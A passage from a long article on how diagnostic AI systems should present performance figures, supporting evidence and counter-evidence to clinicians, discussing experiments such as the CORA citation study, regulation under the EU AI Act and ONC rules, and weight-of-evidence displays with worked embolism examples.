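Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 emergency patients were pregnant, that four of them had a clot, and that the system flagged all four. The screen could correctly show a sensitivity of 100% for pregnant patients. But with only four cases, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 100%, and one missed clot would have lowered the sensitivity to 75%. The specificity would be more reliable because it is based on the 36 pregnant patients without a clot. If the system was right about 31 of them, specificity would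 be 86%, with an interval from roughly 70% to 95%. If the clinician narrowed the group further, to pregnant patients with asthma, there might be no clots from which to calculate sensitivity.

The display should therefore show the counts as well as the percentage. "4 of 4 clots flagged" is much harder to over-interpret than "100%". Developers could also widen the group until it contains enough ill patients, or state that there are too few to judge, so that the clinician knows the overall figure may not apply to this patient. Uncertainty bands also came up in the Dutch interviews by Mingels and colleagues.

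Figures from a hospital's own records can also be misleading, because some missed clots are never found when clinicians scan mainly the patients whom the system flags. Staff who follow the system more closely are likely to find fewer of its misses. In the invented example, if only five of the ten missed clots were found, the records would show 90 of 95 clots flagged, a sensitivity of 95%.

### Showing error rates and certainty

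Schoonderwoerd and colleagues showed the paediatricians error rates in a confusion matrix, a table of correct and wrong results like the one above. It gave sensitivity and specificity for all cases with the same diagnosis or for a selection of them. If that means the same diagnosis from the system, the table would contain only flagged patients. That would be enough to calculate the positive predictive value, but not sensitivity or specificity, which also require patients without a flag.

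The table's format may be partly why one paediatrician couldn't understand it, though the researchers concluded that users need proper training. A reader has to work out whether to divide by the row total or the column total, and one who chooses wrongly will think the chance of a clot is 90% when it is 40%. A sentence such as "Of the last 225 patients flagged here, 90 had a clot" avoids that choice and is probably easier to understand.

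The researchers' five-step verbal scale for certainty was meant to imitate a doctor saying that ADHD was their best guess but that they weren't quite sure. The researchers also switched from defining certainty as the probability of being correct to using a measure based on correlation. As one would expect, the paediatricians rated this design among the least informative about the system's accuracy, because "not quite sure" doesn't indicate how often the system is right at that level of certainty.

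Words also make calibration difficult to check unless developers fix the range of probabilities that each phrase covers. A clearer display might give the estimate with the results for past patients who had similar estimates: "12%. Of 90 past patients with estimates between 10% and 20%, 12 had a clot." This takes up more space, but it lets the clinician see whether such estimates have been right.

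The effect of showing a probability may also depend on what it refers to. Gomez and colleagues cite a skin cancer experiment by Tschandl and colleagues in which clinicians became more accurate when they saw probabilities for several diagnoses. Showing only the probability that a lesion was malignant did not produce the same gain.

### An experiment with performance figures

Gomez and colleagues tested what happens when clinicians see performance figures beside a diagnosis. They analysed the answers of 121 US telehealth providers (60 physician assistants, 48 physicians and 13 nurse practitioners). Each participant judged whether eight patients had strep throat from their age, sex, symptoms and a photograph of the throat.

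For the first four patients, participants saw the Modified Centor score, a common clinical rule. It estimates the probability of strep from age, fever, absence of cough, swollen neck glands and a coating on the tonsils. For the other four, they saw a "positive" or "negative" result from an apparent AI system. The researchers had written these results by hand, and all of them were correct. They randomly assigned participants to see one of three kinds of information beside the result:

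- Performance figures: the system's sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, next to those of the rapid strep test.
- Feature contributions: bars for how much redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry tongue" counted for or against strep.
- Examples: two similar throats with the same prediction and two throats with the opposite one.

| Information shown | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with the advice | Patients without strep sent for a test |
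|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.42 | 30% |
| AI with performance figures | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 45% |
| AI with feature contributions | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 51% |
| AI with examples | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 40% |

Sensitivity was about the same with all three kinds of information. Specificity was significantly higher with examples than with the Centor score or feature contributions. It was also higher with examples than with performance figures (0.90 against 0.77), but that difference was not statistically significant.

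The rise in sensitivity from 0.10 to about 0.6 is much less impressive than it looks. The Centor score gave the patients who had strep only an 11% to 17% probability of having it, so anyone who believed the score and had to choose between positive and negative should have chosen negative. The score is best used to decide whether to test, but the experiment asked participants for a diagnosis. It therefore compared the effect of showing a low probability with the effect of showing the word "positive", which is little evidence of how good the two tools are. The two conditions also used different patients, and each included only two people with strep.

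The design can't show what the performance figures added, because no group saw the AI's result alone. The advice was never wrong, so the design also can't show how clinicians respond to errors, and anyone who always followed the advice would have scored 100% on both sensitivity and specificity. Specificity may have been higher with examples only because they were more persuasive, since agreement was also highest in that group. That persuasiveness would have done harm if the advice had been wrong.

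The experiment shows that clinicians often reject correct advice even with good supporting information. Those who saw performance figures disagreed with the system about three times in ten. They reported trusting and understanding it less than the Centor score (trust was 0.41 points lower on a seven-point scale, after adjustment). They also requested more confirmatory tests for patients without strep, and participants who saw feature contributions but no error rates requested at least as many. Gomez and colleagues' explanation, that clinicians were wary of an unfamiliar tool, fits both groups. Prudence could explain the extra tests in the first group, since a system with imperfect sensitivity will miss some cases and a negative result may deserve a check, but the second group had not seen the error rates.

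The displayed figures were also unrelated to the mock system's performance. The researchers chose values that clinicians would find acceptable and did not vary them. A stronger experiment would show different groups different error rates and give each group wrong advice at the rate it was shown. It could then measure whether clinicians who see a low positive predictive value reject more false alarms, and whether they also reject more correct flags.

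### What developers must disclose

Article 13 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state the level of accuracy users can expect, the metrics used to measure it and, where appropriate, how the system performs for specific groups. It doesn't prescribe particular metrics, such as sensitivity or specificity. The instructions are addressed to the organisation that uses the system, so the figures need not appear on the clinician's screen. Article 14, on human oversight, aims to ensure that the people overseeing a system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and can override its output, but it doesn't require performance figures.

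These duties don't yet apply to diagnostic software. A 2026 amendment postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists medical devices among these products and adds that a system already on the market by then falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The final duties could also be narrower, because the amendment limits some requirements where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to settle the details, according to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, which also describes these limits.

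The United States is abolishing its disclosure rule for predictive AI. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes the rule as the first federal transparency requirement for such AI in certified electronic health records. From January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these included the tool's intended population, its known risks, how its developers had validated it and how well it performed. The information had to be in plain language, but HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that developers could put it behind a link, so a clinician might never have seen it beside an alert.

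ONC, the federal office that certifies health software, issued the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements for decision support from 28 December 2026. The rule also removes the requirement to manage the risks of predictive tools.

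ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association disagreed and asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. The strep-throat experiment gives ONC's argument some support, since it offers no evidence that performance figures helped clinicians more than other information did. But hospitals also need the sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use to work out in advance how many of their own flagged patients will be ill.

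Developers of predictive tools may still have some duties to disclose, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* advises them to check their customer contracts, any FDA requirements that apply and nondiscrimination law. American hospitals will probably have to negotiate for performance figures when they buy software that the FDA's requirements don't cover. They should ask for the counts behind each percentage and for a calibration check on their own patients, because they can't work out from another hospital's 90% sensitivity how many of their own alerts will be false.

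## Supporting evidence

Supporting evidence concerns a single patient and makes the suggested diagnosis more probable, whereas sensitivity and specificity describe how a system performs across many patients. Developers present four kinds of support: attributions and heat maps, the patient's findings matched to known features of the disease, passages from the medical literature, and a rationale written by a language model. Any of these can be accurate even when the diagnosis is wrong.

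### Attributions and heat maps

An attribution is a score for how much one input moved the model's output. Suppose the invented embolism system puts a patient's risk at 30%, and the estimate falls to 18% when the software replaces the patient's low oxygen level with a normal one. Oxygen then gets a score of 12 percentage points. On a scan, the software scores regions of the image and colours them by score to make a heat map.

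Some methods calculate these scores from gradients instead of rerunning the model with altered inputs. A gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input or in one of the network's inner layers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging AI, and found that gradient-based methods were the most common. Grad-CAM, which 20 of the studies used, works on the last convolutional layer, where the network has condensed the image into a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature by its influence on the score for the diagnosis, then adds up the weighted features in each square of the grid. Other methods pass the diagnosis score backwards through the network and divide it among the pixels.

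A heat map shows roughly which part of the image mattered to the model. This is useful when that part is clearly irrelevant, for instance when the map highlights a pacemaker on an X-ray that the model has labelled as pneumonia. But the map doesn't show how the model interpreted the region, or whether that interpretation was right. Attributions also depend on the method used to compute them. Among the intensive-care alerts in Rahman and colleagues' interviews, two methods gave different reasons for the same correct alert.

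### Findings, citations and written rationales

Clinicians think in symptoms and diseases, so some developers build explanations from those. *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support* (Panigutti, Beretta et al., 2023) describes a method for explaining the predictions of a model that reads a patient's history as a sequence of diagnosis codes. The codes form a tree in which acidosis, for example, falls under disorders of fluid and acid-base balance, which fall under metabolic diseases. The method tests how the recorded conditions influence the prediction, using the tree to account for the conditions' medical meaning, and the software turns the result into a sentence. These explanations increased healthcare providers' trust, but the experiment included only correct suggestions, so it did not test whether they would also increase trust in wrong ones.

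Other software could match the patient's findings to a list of disease features. The clinician can check such a list against the record, but a true finding may still be weak support. If 60% of the invented emergency patients with a clot have a fast heart rate, as do 40% of those without a clot, the likelihood ratio is 1.5. A fast heart rate then raises the risk of a clot from 10% to only 14%. Sudden breathlessness is a textbook sign of embolism, but every patient in this group has it, so here it doesn't raise the risk.

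Citations bring in knowledge from outside the patient's record. Chanda and colleagues instructed CORA, their dermatology system, to answer only from the passages it had retrieved. The physician can read these passages, but even a relevant one may not settle the question. Chanda and colleagues cite research showing that the references language models gave often failed to support the models' claims, or even contradicted them. In another experiment they cite, even randomly chosen citations increased people's trust in an answer.

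A written rationale comes from the same kind of model that produced the diagnosis. The clinician can check its facts about the patient and the disease, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached its answer. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a step-by-step rationale can justify a decision after the fact while omitting the information that drove it. *AI Consilium* also cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

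### The right region and the wrong diagnosis

Suppose the invented system also reads chest X-rays, and the patient's X-ray shows a wedge-shaped shadow at the edge of one lung. A clot can cause such a shadow by cutting off the blood supply to part of the lung, but pneumonia can look similar. The system suggests embolism, but the patient has pneumonia.

| Kind of support | What the clinician sees | Why it doesn't rule out pneumonia |
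|---|---|---|
| Heat map | The shadow, coloured red | A model that suggested pneumonia would probably mark the same shadow |
| Clinical findings | Breathlessness, a fast heart rate and low oxygen | All three are common in pneumonia |
| Citation | A textbook passage on wedge-shaped shadows in embolism | The passage doesn't cover how often pneumonia causes them |
| Written rationale | A paragraph that combines the findings and concludes that there is a clot | Nearly the same paragraph could end with pneumonia |

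Everything in the middle column except the rationale's conclusion is correct, so a clinician who checks the facts will find nothing wrong. The heat map is particularly easy to over-interpret. Finding a real abnormality in the red area confirms that the model used the right part of the image, but not that its diagnosis is correct.

Radiologists ran into this limit in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an observation study of software that stages cancer (classifies how far a tumour has spread). Image attributions helped them verify individual lesions, but not the logic the system used to classify them. They were more confident in the system when the attributions matched their own observations. For the patient with pneumonia, the same match would make a wrong diagnosis look more credible.

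A clinician deciding between embolism and pneumonia needs a finding that is much more common in one than in the other. A scan showing that the lung's arteries are open is such a finding, but it is evidence against the system's suggestion of embolism, so a display designed to support that suggestion would leave it out.

### Why support alone is weak evidence

The argument against showing clinicians only supporting material is that a system can produce it for wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, so having support does little to show whether a diagnosis is right.

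A likelihood ratio measures how strongly the presence of supporting evidence indicates that a diagnosis is right. It is the share of right diagnoses shown with support divided by the share of wrong diagnoses shown with support. If the software attaches a heat map to every suggestion, the ratio is one, and the presence of a map is no evidence that the suggestion is right.

Citations do somewhat better, because physicians sometimes read them and find no support for the answer. In the CORA study, three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. By majority rating, at least one citation supported 143 of CORA's 168 correct answers (85%) and 11 of its 24 wrong ones (46%), a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 (counts calculated from the published percentages). A supportive citation raised the chance that CORA was right from 87.5% to 92.9%, but the lack of one was much more informative,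 lowering it to 65.8%.

Chanda and colleagues argue that no source could truly have supported CORA's answer when it was wrong. This may hold for questions such as which drug a guideline recommends, but it is too strict for diagnosis. The textbook passage about wedge-shaped shadows makes embolism more probable, even if the patient turns out to have pneumonia. Better citation checking would remove passages that don't fit the claim, but not passages like this one, which support a wrong diagnosis.

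Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, argues more generally that attributions add no information about the disease, because the software calculates them from the patient's data and the model's prediction. An ideal reasoner who had the data and knew exactly how findings relate to disease would gain nothing from them. Hullman accepts that attributions can still help real clinicians indirectly. A heat map might draw attention to a nodule that the radiologist had missed. An attribution list might show that the model gave a laboratory result more weight than the doctor had, and prompt the doctor to reconsider it. In both cases the benefit comes from looking at the patient's data again, so it should be small when the clinician has already considered the same finding.

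### The CORA study

CORA's citations appear to have influenced physicians more than that likelihood ratio justifies. The 46 physicians came from 21 countries, and 20 of them had at least ten years' experience after residency. Their accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse.

Chanda and colleagues instructed physicians to rate the citations whether or not they thought CORA's answer was right. They then compared decisions in which the physician found at least one supportive citation with those in which the physician found none.

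| Situation | No citation judged supportive | At least one judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians gave way to its wrong answers almost as readily as to its right ones. They switched to CORA's answer in 77% of the cases where it was right and gave up their own right answer in 65% of the cases where it was wrong. Without a supportive citation, the figures were 34% and 8%.

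Deferring to CORA would usually have served physicians well on these questions. In the 144 cases where physician and system disagreed, only one of them was right and a citation seemed supportive, CORA was right 121 times. If physicians had always switched in those cases, they would have corrected 121 errors and lost 23 right answers, a better balance than the 93 errors they did correct and the 15 right answers they lost. Their willingness to defer becomes dangerous when the system is wrong more often, for example with an unusual group of patients, because the citations may look just as convincing there.

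Chanda and colleagues did not assign citation quality at random, so the ratings may partly reflect physicians' decisions rather than influence them. The two figures for resisting wrong advice rest on only 25 and 23 decisions, and their 95% confidence intervals are wide (79% to 100% and 17% to 53%), though they don't overlap. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study can't show what the citations contributed to the gains or losses.

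The setting also limits how far the results apply. All the questions were multiple-choice dermatology questions, with no patient to examine. The researchers used only the questions for which CORA had classified its retrieved passages as sufficient, less than half of the original collection, so physicians saw the system where its library was most useful. The physicians also had to rate every citation before they could continue. A busy clinician may barely glance at the citations, and it is hard to predict whether that would make wrong advice easier or harder to resist.

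Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle the main question. Researchers would show both right and wrong answers, each with a passage that supports it, a passage that only matches its topic, a passage that contradicts it, or no passage.

### Does poor support expose an error?

Clinicians may, however, judge the quality of supporting evidence as well as its presence. If wrong diagnoses tend to come with strange heat maps or irrelevant citations, the evidence can alert clinicians to the error. The CORA physicians usually kept their right answer when they found the citations unsupportive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, describes two studies in which explanations reduced clinicians' trust when the advice was wrong.

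This works reliably only if wrong diagnoses usually come with visibly worse support and clinicians notice the difference. The first condition did not hold for the patient with the wedge-shaped shadow or for the 11 wrong CORA answers that had a supportive citation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the second in a randomised study, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, by giving clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models.

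The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, three using predictions from a standard model and three using predictions from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see image explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

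| Predictions shown | Change from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased model, explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the lost accuracy (interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study therefore can't rule out a useful effect, but even the top of that interval would leave more than a third of the loss in place. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who took the explanation seriously therefore had good reason to doubt the prediction.

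Biased predictions also lowered accuracy much more than standard ones raised it. By the estimates in the table, AI without explanations would lower average accuracy if more than about a fifth of its predictions were biased. With explanations, the threshold would be about a third. That would be a real advantage for explanations, but it depends on two small differences that could be due to chance.

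*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same reply in another experiment, which showed participants the AI's prediction first and the explanation afterwards. When the prediction was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation, and when it was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. The experiment found no sign that explanations help more when the AI is wrong, although its estimate was too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect.

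### Trials that found a benefit

Some explanations improve diagnoses. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work with no AI or with one of several kinds of output from GPT-4, now an old language model. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and typed the diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw a step-by-step rationale of about 190 words, and a third saw a ranked list of possible diagnoses.

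Radiologists who saw the rationale were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the short answer (0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct GPT-4's errors.

Their figures don't support that conclusion when the rationale is compared with the short answer. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave its diagnosis in 30.4% of cases if they saw the rationale, and in 25.0% or 30.6% if they saw the short answer, depending on whether its brief explanation was correct. The rationale seems to have helped mainly when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists then agreed with GPT-4 in 91% to 94% of cases with the rationale, compared with 81% to 90% with the short answer.

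Part of the gain may also have come from better advice. With the prompt for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases instead of 75%, or one more case out of 20. The rationale group still did better even after the analysis was adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But among cases where GPT-4 was either right in all formats or wrong in all formats, the advantage over the short answer (94.0% against 89.6%) was not statistically significant. The trial is decent evidence that a written rationale reduces under-reliance, but it provides no evidence that a rationale reduces over-reliance.

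Marking a region of the image can also help. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues compared such markings with similar images from earlier patients. In their experiment, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with suggestions from a simulated assistant (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*). According to *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), radiologists who saw explanations tied to features of the image itself were more accurate and more receptive to the advice. However, Chanda and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence that heat maps made radiologists quicker to accept both right and wrong diagnoses. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation affected physicians even when they were unaware of it, so asking clinicians whether an explanation swayed them won't reveal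 much about its effect.

Less experienced clinicians may benefit the most from good explanations and also be the least able to recognise bad ones. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility*, less experienced clinicians gained the most from explanations and experts gained no significant benefit. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which explanations, including some written by a language model, made lay people more prone to automation bias, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Lay people are not junior doctors, so the second finding may not apply to less experienced clinicians.

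In the wider literature, the results depend heavily on what is being compared. Of the 34 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured the effect on decisions or accuracy, 23 reported a benefit. One study cited there as positive tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's diagnosis and 88.5% with a heat map as well. Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis, and the further gain with the heat map was not statistically significant. When 45 emergency physicians used an accurate model with heat maps during real shifts, they did not change any of their diagnoses. The scoping review of AI-assisted decisions is less favourable to explanations. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found that performance got worse.

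Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether support makes clinicians accept wrong advice, while 33 measured trust. In one of the six, researchers deliberately selected wrong predictions, and clinicians went along with 86% of them. Only two of the six found that explanations made decisions safer, and both used designs meant to counter automation bias. One added deliberate friction to the decision, and the other showed contrasting explanations, as in a court case.

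## Counter-evidence

Supporting evidence can look as good for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, so a clinician who wants to catch the system's errors also has to look for evidence against its suggestion. This might be a scan that nearly rules out the disease, or merely a blank field in the record. A display that lists both as "evidence against" can mislead a clinician as easily as one that shows only supporting evidence.

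### Contradicting, absent, unexplained and unknown

For the invented patient with a possible embolism, four different things could appear under that heading:

- A contradicting finding, which would be very unlikely if the diagnosis were right. A CT scan that shows the lung's arteries open is the clearest example.
- An expected finding that someone looked for and did not find. Most clots in the lung start in the leg veins, so an ultrasound scan that finds those veins clear counts against an embolism. It doesn't rule one out, because the whole clot may already have moved to the lung.
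- A finding that the diagnosis leaves unexplained, such as thick yellow sputum. An embolism doesn't prevent it, but doesn't normally cause it either.
- Information that nobody collected. If nobody has scanned the patient's legs, the state of the leg veins is simply unknown.

Uncollected information doesn't make the diagnosis less probable, so it isn't really counter-evidence. It is on the list because software and clinicians can easily treat it as an absent finding.

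Findings that the system's diagnosis does not explain are probably the hardest to judge. Yellow sputum counts against embolism only because pneumonia would explain it. An old rash that neither disease explains should not change the estimate. A patient with pneumonia can also have a clot, in which case the system's diagnosis of embolism is correct but incomplete.

### Weighing the findings

The weight of evidence puts all these findings on one scale. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues define it as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

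weight of a finding = log (probability of the finding under the diagnosis / probability of the finding under the alternatives)

A positive weight supports the diagnosis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero does neither. Adding the weights to the logarithm of the prior odds gives the logarithm of the odds after the findings:

log odds after = prior log odds + sum of the weights

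This is equivalent to multiplying the odds by likelihood ratios, but it uses addition. Logarithms also make opposite findings easy to compare. Likelihood ratios of 0.4 and 2.5 cancel exactly, which is clear from their weights of −0.398 and +0.398 but not from the ratios themselves, because 0.4 looks closer to 1.

Suppose the invented patient has four relevant findings, with likelihood ratios that are also invented. One in ten such patients has a clot, so the prior odds are 1 to 9.

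| Finding | Likelihood ratio | Weight (base 10) | Chance of a clot so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | −0.954 (prior log odds) | 10% |
| Operation two weeks ago | 4 | +0.602 | 31% |
| Earlier clot, three years ago | 2.5 | +0.398 | 53% |
| Thick yellow sputum | 0.4 | −0.398 | 31% |
| No clot in the leg veins on ultrasound | 0.3 | −0.523 | 12% |

The chance of a clot is about 53% given only the two supporting findings, but about 12% given all four, which is barely higher than before anyone examined the patient. A clinician who saw only the supporting findings might start blood thinners while waiting for a lung scan, while one who saw all four would probably scan first. The scan is still worthwhile, because 12% is above the 10% threshold for an alert.

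"The alternatives" in the formula are all the other possible diagnoses together. In Le and colleagues' example, a patient has Covid, influenza or pneumonia, so the alternatives to Covid are influenza and pneumonia. The weight of a finding therefore depends on which other diagnoses are common. Yellow sputum counts more heavily against embolism when many breathless patients have pneumonia than when most have heart failure. A hospital therefore can't safely use another hospital's weights, just as it can't safely use another hospital's predictive values.

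### When "not recorded" becomes "absent"

If nobody had scanned this patient's legs, the other three findings would put the chance of a clot at 31%. But if the software treated the empty field as "no clot in the leg veins", it would apply the likelihood ratio of 0.3 and lower the estimate to 12%. The clinician would also see a reassuring line about clear leg veins, even though no scan had been done.

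An empty field has a likelihood ratio, which depends on why it is empty. If doctors scanned legs at random, the ratio would be 1, and a missing scan shouldn't change the estimated chance of a clot. But they presumably scan more often when they suspect one. If 70% of patients with a clot and 80% of those without one had no leg scan, the ratio for a missing scan would be about 0.88, and the patient's chance of a clot would fall only from 31% to 28%. A model trained on hospital records can learn this pattern, which may improve its estimates. But the pattern reflects how strongly doctors suspected a clot, so the display shouldn't present a missing scan as a finding about the patient's veins.

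The same confusion can occur in a sentence that reads well. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*, Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) generated written arguments about patients who had briefly lost consciousness. One argument ruled out a psychogenic seizure, which resembles an epileptic one but has a psychological cause, partly because no psychiatric conditions "are known". That could mean that a doctor asked about psychiatric illness and the patient had none, or that nobody asked. Only the first would be counter-evidence. The underlying model encoded each variable as present or absent, and the reader can't tell from the sentence why this one was encoded as absent.

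Clinicians may not think to check how the system established that a finding was present or absent, which would expose this error. Of the 20 elements that Schoonderwoerd and colleagues showed the paediatricians, this was one of only five with a median rating of 3 or lower in at least one of the two system situations. The paediatricians did want to know what information would make the diagnosis more certain. In the researchers' example, questions about impulsivity help to predict ADHD, but the answers are missing for this child. Describing a gap in the record this way suggests what the clinician could ask next.

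A display can prevent most confusion between absent and unrecorded findings by labelling each one "found", "looked for and not found" or "not recorded", and showing weights only for the first two. This requires records that distinguish a negative answer from a question nobody asked, and free-text notes often don't.

### Counting one finding twice

Adding up the weights is correct only if having one finding does not make another more or less likely, both among patients with a clot and among patients without one.

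Real findings often break this rule. If the software lists the patient's fever as a fifth finding, also with a likelihood ratio of 0.4, its estimate of the chance of a clot drops from 12% to 5%, below the alert threshold. But if everyone with thick yellow sputum has a fever, the fever adds no information. The chance is still 12%, and the alert has disappeared because the software counted a probable chest infection twice.

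Overlap between findings that count against a clot is hard to avoid, because patients without a clot have different conditions. Some have pneumonia and tend to have both fever and sputum, while others have heart failure and tend to have neither, so the two findings go together across the group. Findings that support a clot can overlap too. For example, a recent operation and several days in bed are largely the same risk factor.

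The exact solution is to calculate each weight among patients who already have the earlier findings. The fever's likelihood ratio among patients with yellow sputum would then be close to 1, and its weight close to zero. With many findings, developers soon have too few such patients, so they often assume the findings are independent. Le and colleagues assumed independence in an experiment on estimating house prices, although the features included construction quality and kitchen quality, which surely overlap.

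### From codebreaking to GLADYS

The weight of evidence is a much older idea than explainable AI. During the Second World War, Alan Turing added up logarithms of likelihood ratios to test guesses about the settings of German Enigma machines. I. J. Good, a statistician who worked with him, later developed the idea, notably in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). Turing measured evidence in bans, and one ban of evidence multiplies the odds by ten. The two supporting findings in the table add up to exactly one ban.

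David Spiegelhalter and Robin Knill-Jones applied the method to diagnosis in 1984 with GLADYS, the Glasgow Dyspepsia System, which assessed patients with indigestion. For a possible diagnosis such as a peptic ulcer, it listed the patient's symptoms as evidence for and against, each with a score, and combined these with a starting score to reach a probability. The clinician could see which symptoms had raised or lowered the probability and question any of them.

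Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones also adjusted the simple weights with logistic regression, which estimates all the weights together, so that overlapping symptoms aren't counted twice. The result is still a list that a clinician can add up by hand.

### Bars for and against

The paediatric study by Schoonderwoerd and colleagues included a similar display. Two bars at the top showed the total evidence for and against ADHD, with a bar for each finding underneath. The researchers took the idea of totals from a 2006 design by Poulin and colleagues, which also used weights of evidence. They drew all the bars in the same direction to make their lengths easier to compare, whereas some charts of this kind draw supporting and opposing bars in opposite directions. Colour distinguished the two kinds of evidence.

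That is a sensible choice for comparing one finding with another, but the totals can mislead. For the invented patient, the evidence for embolism totals 1.000 and the evidence against it 0.921, so the supporting bar would be slightly longer. A clinician could reasonably conclude that embolism is a little more likely than not, when the chance is 12%. The bars leave out the prior odds, which count against embolism more heavily than either contrary finding. Adding "nine in ten such patients have no clot" to the opposing side raises its total to 1.875 and makes its bar the longer one. The paediatric designs showed prevalence on a different screen.

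Information that could have made the diagnosis more certain was on yet another screen, so a clinician who opened only the bars would not have seen which questions were still unanswered.

*Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer tool, a web application for skin lesions. The clinician uploads a magnified image, selects one of seven diagnoses and sees the evidence for and against it. In one version, the features have medical names, such as "regular pigmentation". In the other, the software finds and numbers the features itself, and marked examples from other images show what each number refers to. The numbered version needs training images labelled only with the diagnosis, but a claim such as "Feature 3 counts against melanoma" is hard to check. The models were about as accurate as the original image classifiers, but the paper leaves evaluation by medical experts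 to future work.

Findings with no medical relevance can also receive weight when the weights come from data. *Towards the New XAI* gives the example of dense hair in a skin image, and proposes that the clinician multiply each weight by the finding's importance, which would be zero for the hair. A knowledgeable clinician could correct the model this way, but one who is attached to a diagnosis could just as easily rate the findings that contradict it as unimportant.

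In the house-price experiment, lay people judged whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. One group saw the system's prediction and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence with the prediction hidden, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction. Le and colleagues report that the third group made better decisions than either of the others. It also relied less on wrong predictions than the first group, but slightly more often relied too little on correct ones. Since all three groups saw evidence on both sides, the experiment can't show what the contrary evidence contributed. It does suggest that evidence about every possible answer is more useful than evidence about only one.

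### Ruling out the other diagnoses

Sudden loss of consciousness is a good test for arguments on both sides, because a patient has often recovered by the time a doctor arrives and no single symptom settles the cause. The three main candidates are an epileptic seizure, a faint (syncope) and a psychogenic non-epileptic seizure. Doctors often have to combine weak arguments for one with reasons for excluding the others. Liedeker and colleagues had a model generate three kinds of argument, each from two features per diagnosis:

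- Attribution: the patient very likely fainted, because the episodes occur only while standing or walking and lying down can help.
- Counterfactual: a seizure would be the most likely diagnosis if the brain-wave recording (EEG) showed signs typical of epilepsy and the episodes did not start only from standing or walking.
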